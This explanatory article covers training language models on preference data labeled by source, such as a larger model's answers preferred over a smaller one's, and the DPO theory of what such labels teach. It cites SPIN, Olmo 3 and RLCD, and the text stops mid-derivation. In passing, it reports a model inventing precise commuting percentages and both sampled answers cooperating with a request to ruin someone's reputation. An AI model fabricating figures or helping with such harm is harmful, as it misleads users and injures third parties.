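# Labeling training data by its source instead of judging its content

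## What does it mean to label data by its source?

Developers of language models usually find out which training texts are good by having a person or another model read and rate them. They can instead infer a text's quality from its source, which takes less work. For example, some training pipelines rank a large model's answer above a small model's answer, or human writing above machine writing, without anyone inspecting the text.

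Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They gave the same prompts to two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and one with 1.5 billion. One prompt asked how many cupcakes are left if Dani brings 30 to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, three students are out sick, and everyone present gets one. The larger model counted 26 people and correctly answered 4. The smaller model left out the two adults and answered 6. The pipeline labeled the larger model's answer as better, and would have done so even if that answer had been wrong, because it compared only the models' sizes.

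A *source label* is a quality label that a text gets because of who or what produced it, without anyone reading it. A *content label* comes from a person, a model or a checking program that examined the text. A text's *generator* is the model or person that produced it.

Developers commonly use three source rules, preferring a larger model's answers to a smaller one's, a newer model's to an older one's, and a human's to a machine's. The cupcake pair follows the size rule. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the age rule, taking rejected answers from a past version of a model and chosen ones from a future version, although it also uses a judge. The human rule is the least well supported as a guide to answer quality. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that strong models now write better training answers than most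 human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A developer may still favor human text for other reasons, such as the fear that models lose variety when they train repeatedly on machine output.

Labeling data by its source still depends indirectly on someone reading and judging content. Geng and colleagues could use model size as a proxy for quality because the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 on eleven benchmarks and the smaller one averaged 45.8, and somebody had to write those benchmarks and score the answers. The pipeline then applies this evidence about each model's overall performance to every text the model generates.

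### How a label enters training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The methods below all change $\theta$ to raise or lower these probabilities.

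*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest. The developer supplies example responses, and training raises the probability of each by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This loss has no term for a bad response, so a source label can affect training only when the developer uses it to decide whose responses to include.

If another model wrote the responses, SFT is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model (the *student*) on the outputs of another (the *teacher*). In an older and stricter sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which gives it more information than the teacher's text alone. Developers usually treat the teacher's output as good because the teacher is the stronger model. This labels the data by its source, although many developers also filter the output, a step that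 Lambert considers crucial.

Other methods learn from comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, the *chosen* response $y_c$ and the *rejected* response $y_r$. Developers can use such pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparison in which the probability that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

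$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

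*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO began. For each response $y$ it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which equals the difference

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

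The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big).$$

The logarithm $h(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Multiplied by $\beta$, it replaces the reward model's score. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, whatever its content. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

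The number $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. DPO derives from an objective that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes movement more. In the loss, reaching a margin of two points with $\beta = 1$ requires the chosen response's logarithm to exceed the rejected one's by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference must be 20, so the model has to change much more to lower the loss by the same amount.

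Because only the difference counts, the probability of the chosen response can fall during training as long as that of the rejected response falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO. Another problem is that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so length alone can produce large values. Geng and colleagues divide each logarithm by the number of tokens in its response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* and note that this length normalization reduces the bias toward length.

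Neither preference loss depends on how $y_c$ was chosen. A careful reader's judgment and a label based only on the size of the model that wrote the response enter the formula in the same place and with the same weight.

*On-policy data* are responses that the model in training produced itself. DPO often uses a fixed collection of response pairs from other models instead. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, included some on-policy responses so that training would act on the kind of text its model writes. Geng and colleagues put more weight on the *quality delta*, which is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Source labels work with both approaches. In one experiment by Geng and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with its own answers as the chosen responses and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family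 as the rejected ones.

### Why skip the reading

A *judge* is a person or language model that reads responses and compares them. Judges cost money, but a source label is free once the responses exist. The Tülu 3 preference data started from 271,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues put the cost of having OpenAI's GPT-4o score the responses at about $10,000, or nearly four cents a prompt. Lambert gives a price of $1 to more than $10 for one human preference, compared with less than a cent for one from a model, so a single human comparison for each Tülu 3 prompt would cost at least $271,000. Avoiding these costs is a serious saving for a university group, but $10,000 is little money for a company that trains frontier models, so it would need another reason to use source labels.

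Judges also make mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favored the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but random choices would match about half the time. Language models are more consistent, but they aren't neutral. The three model judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. All three tended to favor whichever response came second, even though the order was random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. The prompts had no objectively correct answer, so part of the disagreement with people may be a difference of taste. Curci and colleagues list other influences on model judges, including length, formatting and how closely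 the response resembles the judge's own style.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. A source rule has no noise, because it always gives the same pair the same label, but that consistency doesn't show whether the label is correct.

Finally, some answers may be too hard for any available judge. Geng and colleagues mention doctoral-level synthesis of scientific literature, where good supervision is costly, and a unified theory of physics, which is beyond human expertise. A source label is as easy to apply to a proposed theory of physics as to the answer to a simple arithmetic problem. This is the most ambitious argument for the method and also the least secure, because the evidence that bigger models give better answers comes from tasks that people could score, and assuming the same holds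 for tasks they can't score is an extrapolation.

### What the student may learn instead

A rule that labels answers by which model generated them can be right on average and still be wrong about many individual pairs. The size rule, for example, always marks the larger model's answer as chosen. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.7% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 66.2%. If their errors were independent, only the larger model would be right on 26% of problems, only the smaller model would be right on 15%, and both would be right or both wrong on the other 59%. Both models probably fail on many of the same hard problems, which would make the first two figures smaller.

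A student that predicted those labels from correctness alone, and guessed whenever correctness did not separate the two answers, would match the label on about 56% of pairs. It would do better if it also considered other aspects of quality, but no judgment of quality could beat recognizing which model wrote each answer. Recognizing the model would predict every label, because the model determines the label.

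Curci and colleagues argue that two fixed generators leave systematic traces in their text, and that these traces predict the label whether or not the chosen response is better. This is the central worry about source labels. Such traces, or *source cues*, include length, formatting and habitual opening phrases. The Qwen pairs contain plausible candidates. When asked whether "thrifty" was the right word for a man who haggled over a used car, both models correctly answered "Yes", and the larger one added a short explanation. When asked when humans first settled the world, the larger model gave a numbered list with bold headings and the smaller one a plain paragraph. On the cupcake sum, however, the smaller model began with a numbered plan.

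Average length differs too. In a similar dataset that Geng and colleagues made from two Llama models, chosen responses averaged 779 tokens and rejected ones 1,041. They suspect the gap arises because the small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. In the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o judged and which came from many generators, the averages were 444 for chosen responses and 441 for rejected ones.

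A source cue is not always bad to learn. Curci and colleagues separate features that a developer wants the model to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, from *spurious features*, such as length, formatting and style, which may predict the label in the training data but are not part of quality. This distinction can depend on judgment. The prompt in the haggling question asked for "Yes" or "No", so the added explanation could count as useful reasoning or as a failure to follow the instruction.

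The worry contains three separate claims, which call for different evidence.

*The label is often wrong.* A developer can check this without training a model by having a judge read a sample of pairs and counting how often it disagrees with the labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, its choices matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the share of pairs on which it disagreed, about one in five, is not the same as the label's error rate.

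*The label is right, but the student learns it through a source cue.* A student could fit the correct cupcake label by learning to avoid numbered plans, without learning any arithmetic. Counting wrong labels would never reveal this. The test has to include examples where the cue doesn't match the quality, such as good answers in the style of the weaker generator.

*The resulting model is worse.* Testing this claim requires comparing the trained model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A student model may improve on its starting point and still perform worse than the same model trained on judged pairs.

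Any of these can be true without the others. Wrong labels may largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs, and a student may learn a harmless formatting habit along with better answers. A model can also get worse for a reason unrelated to label errors or cues. Geng and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter student got worse when they paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32-billion-parameter version. They suggest that both sets of answers were much stronger than the student's own, so DPO trained the student away from good behavior by making the rejected answers less likely.

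## Which training pipelines use the source as the label?

Since 2023, developers have used source labels to train reward models, to pick the preferred answers directly in DPO, and to weight examples in SFT. The early pipelines relied on models that are now obsolete. Recent open models are trained with a simpler version of the method, which most often labels a large Qwen model's answers as better than a tiny one's.

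### Ranking generators by strength

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to train an assistant without collecting human ratings on a large scale or copying a proprietary model. They used LLaMA, a family of text-prediction models from Meta that had not been trained as assistants. Such a model behaves more like an assistant if its prompt begins with example conversations, so they assumed that a response is usually better if it comes from a larger model, or from a prompt with more or better examples.

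Their pipeline, ALMoST, started from about 10,000 machine-written queries. Five combinations of model and prompt answered each one, and the researchers fixed the ranking in advance, from best to worst:

1. the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with three example conversations that the researchers wrote to show faithful, longer answers
2. the same model with five examples from an existing set that shows helpful, honest and harmless behavior
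3. the 13-billion-parameter model with three examples from that set
4. the 7-billion-parameter model with three of them
5. the 7-billion-parameter model with one

Five ranked responses make ten pairs, so the queries could have produced up to 100,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues kept 13,000. They found that the ranking was often wrong for individual responses and that these errors made reward-model training unstable, so they added two filters. The first removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response was suspiciously short. For the second, they trained a separate reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question site StackExchange and dropped every pair that this model ranked in the opposite order. ALMoST is therefore only partly a source-labeled pipeline, because every label also had to match the ranking of a model that evaluated the text.

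The surviving pairs were used to train the main reward model. The top-ranked combination then generated four candidate responses for each turn of a simulated conversation, and the reward model selected the best. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA underwent supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 of these conversations, followed by reinforcement learning to make its responses earn higher reward. In 55% of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting model to Alpaca, a model of the same size trained on a proprietary OpenAI model's answers.

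The prompt for the top-ranked combination encouraged longer answers, so a response's length was a cue to its source. Kim and colleagues knew that a reward model could become biased toward length, so they accepted a chosen response if it was either the longer of the pair or not unusually short for its query.

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, did without the filters. They took the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset and collected an answer to each from the OpenAI models InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In every pair, they labeled the stronger model's answer as the chosen response. They estimated that having GPT-4 judge the pairs instead would cost $150,000 for five million examples, the size of the dataset Microsoft used to train its Orca model.

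The order of the three models comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare answers. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with InstructGPT and 83.5% of those with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT won 89.4% against InstructGPT. GPT-4 was judging its own answers in two of these three comparisons. Even if its judgments were sound, always labeling GPT-4's answer as better than ChatGPT's would pick the worse answer in about one in six pairs.

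Xu and colleagues also used the source to decide how difficult a pair was. Training began with GPT-4 against InstructGPT, where the gap was widest, and gradually moved to pairs of models closer in strength. They reported that this order worked better than mixing the pairs.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that pairs labeled by source are most useful after ordinary imitation. They started with a LLaMA model already trained on ChatGPT's answers. One pass of DPO on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers gave it a 70.4% win rate against the starting model, compared with 65.1% for one pass of SFT on GPT-4's answers. But DPO took about three times as long per pass, and three passes of SFT reached 72.8%. Adding DPO after those three passes raised the win rate to 77.3%. They then applied the method to Microsoft's 13-billion-parameter Orca. Intel's Orca pairs, a public dataset whose name traces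 back to the same project, label GPT-4's answers as better than those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Weighting examples and naming their source

A source label can also work without pairs. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, of which GPT-4 had produced around 6,000 and the weaker GPT-3.5 the rest. Plain SFT would treat them all alike. OpenChat gives every GPT-4 conversation a reward of 1 and every GPT-3.5 conversation a smaller constant $\alpha$, and training maximizes

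$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is a tag that names the source. This is SFT with a weight on each example. A GPT-4 conversation counts $e^{(1-\alpha)/\beta}$ times as much as a GPT-3.5 conversation. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5, for instance, the factor would be 2.7, and the GPT-4 conversations would make up about 20% of the total weight instead of 9%.

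With weights like these, GPT-3.5's text would still dominate, so during training a short label in front of each turn also shows whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 produced the conversation. When people use the finished model, the software always inserts the GPT-4 label, so the model answers in the way it learned to associate with GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues gave the student model the source of each conversation, so it didn't have to infer the source from the text. But the label doesn't separate quality from style. The model learns to associate the GPT-4 label with everything that distinguishes GPT-4's conversations, including GPT-4's phrasing and the kinds of questions people asked it.

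### Preferring human answers to the model's own

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned an ordinary SFT dataset into preference pairs. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already trained on the dataset and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes its own answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The dataset's answer, which the method assumes a human wrote, becomes the chosen response, and the model's answer becomes the rejected one.
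3. The model trains on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, using its own state at the start of the round as the reference model.

The updated model then writes new answers, which replace or join the old rejected ones. One example in the paper is a question about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and suggests buses. The model's answer puts cars first at 55% and gives other precise percentages, all apparently invented. SPIN rejects the second answer because the model wrote it. That teaches the model not to make up figures, but it also trains the model against answering "cars", which may well be correct for a British city of that size.

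Training stops making progress when the two sources become indistinguishable. If the model already produces answers with exactly the same probabilities as the dataset, the chosen and rejected answers are random draws from one distribution. Any score a model could assign then has the same average for both, so the average margin between them is zero. Because the loss curve is convex, margins scattered around zero give a higher average loss than a margin of exactly zero. The round therefore begins at the lowest possible loss, 0.69.

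SPIN aims to make the model match its source, so quality improves only as far as the source is better than the model. It tries to remove any difference between the two, whether a factual error or a habit of using bullet points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits what the model can achieve.

The experiments took their prompts and answers from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so they compared a weaker machine with a stronger one, not with humans. Over several rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, which fits the prediction that the gains shrink as the model approaches its target.

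### Size-labeled pairs in recent models

Geng and colleagues developed their size rule to replace the judged Tülu 3 recipe. In that recipe, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. They kept the prompts and the student but replaced the large generators and the judge with two small models. When a 3-billion-parameter model generated the chosen responses, producing the answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the trained student performed about as well as the one trained on judged data.

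Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), published the same month, describes a practical use of the rule. The 3-billion-parameter model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For direct answers, the developers used the judged Tülu 3 preference data. That dataset contained no reasoning text, so they generated new pairs for the reasoning mode and always preferred the answer from Qwen3-32B to the one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. They trained on both sets with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable.

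The Allen Institute for AI used the same two Qwen models for Olmo 3 Think, its open reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the larger Qwen model's reasoning made the student worse. The developers therefore contrasted the larger model's answers with much weaker ones, choosing the weakest generator they could to widen the gap in quality.

They built the dataset in three steps. First they gathered prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, science, safety and general conversation, and had both Qwen models answer them. Then they filtered the chosen answers to remove irrelevant topics and text that mentioned other model developers. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because they thought an incorrect answer might provide a useful contrast. Finally they chose the mix of prompts. Reasoning answers are long and take a lot of compute to train on, so they tested different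 mixes with ordinary short answers first, then used the best mixes with reasoning answers. The final pool held 200,000 prompts.

The one-sided filter can itself create a source cue. If an answer from the small Qwen model includes the name of its maker, that text can remain among the rejected responses, while the filter removes similar statements from the chosen ones. Here the cue is probably useful, since Olmo should not present itself as Qwen.

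*Olmo 3* also gives a practical reason for labeling by model size instead of using a judge. A judged dataset needs a varied pool of models so that some answers are clearly better than others, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning. The developers had such a pool for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, and combined the two methods. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 124,942 of the roughly 259,800 pairs in that dataset came from the size rule. The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 used size labels where judged data were hard to make, but neither stopped using judges entirely.

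EngGPT2, a 2026 model for the Italian market, follows SmolLM3 in building its preference data from paired answers by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The data total about a billion tokens and cover both its reasoning and direct modes. A shortage of models can't fully explain the choice of Qwen models, because its developers had access to reasoning models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, whose answers they used for supervised fine-tuning. The recipe was also convenient, since it already existed and needs only two models to generate answers and none to judge them.

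*Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models for national use, shows that judging content instead is practical. Each model in a pool of open models answers the prompt, and a judge ranks the answers. The pool contains no model from the judge's own family, so the judge can't favor related models. The best answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either the second-best answer or the answer of the model in training, if that answer ranked third or lower.

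Size labels also spread when developers reuse finished datasets, sometimes in experiments on quite different questions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that combines two kinds of network architecture, reuses the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects the behavior of models trained on it, also trained its models with Olmo 3's SFT and DPO procedure, using about 150,000 preference pairs.

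Other groups have varied the generators to study the rule. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applies it to reasoning problems with two model families, one ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters and the other from 3 to 32 billion. Curci and colleagues regenerated an OLMo 2 preference dataset with several pairs of models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. They also tried drawing the two generators for each prompt from a larger pool, still labeling the larger model's answer as chosen. A model can then supply the chosen answer for one prompt and the rejected answer for another, so its habits predict the label less reliably.

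### Preferring newer versions

Pipelines rarely use the age rule on its own. Xu and colleagues ranked OpenAI's models by strength, which matched their order of release. SPIN uses age for only half of each pair, since the rejected answers come from earlier versions of the model and the chosen ones come from a fixed dataset.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which also relies on a judge, takes the rejected response from a past version of the model and the preferred response from a future version. It modifies a method in which a model writes several answers, judges them itself and trains on the best and worst. In that method, the worst answers improve along with the model, so the difference between best and worst shrinks. Using two versions of the model preserves the difference.

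Two versions of one model probably share more habits than two separate models do, which should leave fewer source cues, but the later version is not always better. Hugging Face found that SmolLM3 had become worse at handling long documents by the end of its preference training, and traced the loss to an earlier stage that taught it to reason. It repaired the damage by averaging the parameters of the final model (weighted 0.9) with those of an earlier version (weighted 0.1). A rule that always prefers the later version's answer could have chosen the worse answers to questions about long documents.

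### When the prompt decides the label

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used a single model to write both responses in each pair. To train for harmlessness, they gave the model the same conversation twice, once with a note that the assistant's reply was harmless and once with a note that it was harmful. They automatically labeled the reply to the first prompt as the chosen response. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to guide reinforcement learning.

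This is a boundary case. The same model generates both responses, so the label does not depend on which model wrote them. But it still depends entirely on how each response was produced, and nobody reads the responses to check whether the model followed the note. ALMoST also includes such cases, because its ranking has pairs in which the same LLaMA model answered with different examples in its prompt.

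Yang and colleagues took more care than most to avoid spurious features. They kept the two prompts as similar as possible, often changing only a word or two, so that the responses would differ in harmlessness and little else. Using two models of different sizes doesn't give this control, because the models can differ in many ways at once.

RLCD's developers compared it with a method in which the model answers the same prompt twice and then judges its own answers, which were often too similar to rank. In one example, a user wanted help ruining someone's reputation, and both answers cooperated, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data, human raters gave RLCD an average harmlessness score of 5.62, against 3.38 for the judged method. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29. Labeling answers without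 reading them had a much smaller advantage when the judge was more capable.

*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a family of Hebrew language models, uses a similar technique for a narrower purpose: teaching the model to reply in the right language after it uses an external tool. When sampling responses, the developers added an instruction to answer in Hebrew or English, then deleted it from the finished pairs so that the model had to learn the behavior without it. The developers could easily verify these labels because a simple program can detect a response's language.

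## What do such labels teach in theory?

Suppose one generator, $c$, writes every chosen response in a dataset and another, $r$, writes every rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the optimal score for a response depends only on how much more likely $c$ is than $r$ to write it. Features such as correctness or bullet points therefore raise the score if they appear more often in $c$'s responses than in $r$'s.

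### The ideal reward

Let $p_c(y \mid x)$ and $p_r(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that generators $c$ and $r$ answer prompt $x$ with response $y$. The *density ratio* $p_c/p_r$ is how many times more likely $c$ is than $r$ to produce that response.

Take two particular responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. If the generators write independently, the dataset pairs a chosen $a$ with a rejected $b$ with probability $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, leaving out $x$ for brevity. The reverse pair has probability $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. Among all pairs made of these two responses, the share in which $a$ is the chosen one is therefore

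$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(a)\,p_r(b) + p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}\right).$$

A reward model with scores $R$ predicts that this share is $\sigma(R(a) - R(b))$. Its average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share, so the two differences inside $\sigma$ must match for every pair of responses. That gives

$$R(x, y) = \log\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)} + k(x).$$

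The constant $k(x)$ can take any value for each prompt, because the loss compares only responses to the same prompt. It doesn't affect later training either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that rewards differing only by such a constant imply the same preferences and the same best model.

With content labels, the same loss produces a different reward. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) analyzes the case where a person picks each option with probability proportional to how strongly they favor it. The ideal reward is then the logarithm of that person's preference for a response, plus a constant. This reward reproduces the person's taste, including any biases, whereas a reward trained on source labels reproduces the difference between two writers.

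*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that small differences, such as verb choice or response format, can dominate what a reward model learns from such labels.

This is more likely with longer responses. The density ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so small differences in habit compound. If $c$ is 5% more likely than $r$ to write each of 100 tokens, it is about 131 times more likely to write the whole response. By contrast, a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic problem may differ in only one token.

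The derivation also assumes that either generator could have written any response in the data. If only $c$ uses a certain phrase, the ratio is infinite and no finite score is ideal. Training can then keep lowering the loss by raising the reward for that phrase.

### What DPO does with the ratio

In DPO, $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the place of the reward. Setting that quantity equal to the ideal reward and solving for the trained model, which researchers call the *policy*, gives

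$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved this formula without the original DPO derivation's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Source labels satisfy that model anyway when the generators write independently, with the logarithm of the density ratio as the score. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) also shows that, at the optimum, the policy's odds of one response against another equal the reference model's odds times the $1/\beta$ power of the odds that the data favor the first response. Inserting the odds for source labels yields the same policy.

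The result depends on $\beta$ and on the reference model, where training starts. If the reference model is $r$ and $\beta$ is 1, $r$ cancels out and the policy matches $c$ exactly. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy exaggerate whatever distinguishes $c$ from $r$. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the policy is proportional to $p_c^2/p_r$. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for $\beta$, which raises the density ratio to a power between 10 and 33. In the length-normalized loss, the exponent is the number of tokens divided by $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ are not comparable between the two versions.

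Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, and the average number of headings in its answers rose from 5.9 to 81.

If training starts from $c$, the policy moves past $c$ at any value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ it is again proportional to $p_c^2/p_r$. This describes the experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller relative. Imitating its own answers had nothing new to teach it, but the contrast with the weaker model gave it a direction in which to move. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works backward from the result. For any target policy $\pi^*$, it derives the one distribution of rejected responses that leads there from the model's own chosen ones:

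$$p_r(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The rejected responses must therefore contain more of whatever the target policy should produce less often.

Overshooting is a problem for SPIN, which repeatedly trains a model to prefer a dataset's answers to its own. Chen and colleagues derived the same formula for it, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and every round reached its optimum, the first round would take the model from $r$ to $p_c^2/p_r$ and the second would take it back to $r$. With a smaller $\lambda$, each swing would be larger than the last. Chen and colleagues note that raising $\lambda$ as the model approaches its target makes training more stable. Their measured gains shrank smoothly from round to round, which suggests that real rounds stop well short of the optimum.

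### A worked example

An invented example applies these formulas to quality and style. Suppose that a style mark, such as a bold heading, appears in 90% of $c$'s answers and 10% of $r$'s. For any prompt, $c$ answers correctly 70% of the time and $r$ 50%. Within each generator, the style mark and correctness are independent, and the generators differ in no other way. The last column shows the ideal DPO policy when training starts from $r$ with $\beta = 0.5$.

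| Type of answer | Share of $c$'s answers | Share of $r$'s answers | Ideal reward | Share of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with mark | 63% | 5% | 2.53 | 84.4% |
| Wrong, with mark | 27% | 5% | 1.69 | 15.5% |
| Correct, without mark | 7% | 45% | −1.86 | 0.1% |
| Wrong, without mark | 3% | 45% | −2.71 | 0.02% |

A wrong answer with the mark scores about 3.55 points higher than a correct answer without it. The reward model therefore predicts a 97% probability that the label favors the wrong answer. This prediction is accurate, since $c$ almost certainly wrote the marked answer.

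Among training pairs in which exactly one response is correct, the ideal reward ranks the correct response higher in 75%, slightly more than the 70% for the source label itself. But when the correct response came from $r$, the reward ranks it higher only 19% of the time. The average looks decent because $c$ is usually right, but the reward model fails on most pairs where the label is wrong.

The policy nevertheless gives correct answers 84.5% of the time, more often than either generator, and 99.9% of its answers carry the mark. Both rates can be high because the mark stops distinguishing answers once nearly all of them have it. Between two marked answers, the reward favors the correct one by 0.85 points, so correctness can still improve.

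Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO, and that a trained model can't reasonably be expected to do much better than those responses. This is true when the model starts from $r$ and $\beta = 1$, because the policy is then correct exactly as often as $c$. Their formula doesn't imply this limit when $\beta$ is smaller, as the example shows.

Their experiments, which used a reward model to sort responses by quality, show that better chosen responses help. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap to the rejected ones about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points to a length-corrected AlpacaEval score. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The quality of the chosen responses therefore mattered more than the gap in their data, but these results don't show that it limits how good the trained model can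 get.

The example is too optimistic in another way. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same calculation gives a policy that is correct 99.98% of the time, which no one should expect from such data. The formula assumes that the student can recognize a correct answer to every prompt and make it more likely without changing anything else. A student can't do this for a problem it can't solve, but it can easily add a bold heading, and networks tend to learn easy features first. Real training is therefore likely to fall further short of the ideal on correctness than on style.

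The generators must also produce some good answers. Pan and colleagues proved that the DPO loss gives no direct signal to raise the probability of a response that neither generator would write. Their proof treats each response separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all responses, so it may still generalize from similar ones.

The mark in the example is harmless, but the policy would adopt a harmful one, such as a tone of false confidence, just as completely.

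### How well a single feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues measure the usefulness of a source cue by asking how often it alone would identify the chosen response. Let $f$ be a feature that a response either has or lacks, and let $p_f(c)$ and $p_f(r)$ be the shares of each generator's responses that have it. A simple predictor picks the response with the feature, and guesses if both responses have it or neither does. Suppose first that $c$ uses the feature more often. The predictor is right whenever only $c$'s response has the feature, and in half of the cases where the responses match:

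$$\text{Acc}_f = p_f(c)\big(1 - p_f(r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[p_f(c)\,p_f(r) + \big(1 - p_f(c)\big)\big(1 - p_f(r)\big)\Big].$$

Multiplying this out, the products of $p_f(c)$ and $p_f(r)$ cancel and leave $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_f(c) - p_f(r)\big)$. If $r$ uses the feature more often, the predictor should pick the response without it, which reverses the sign of the difference. In general, then,

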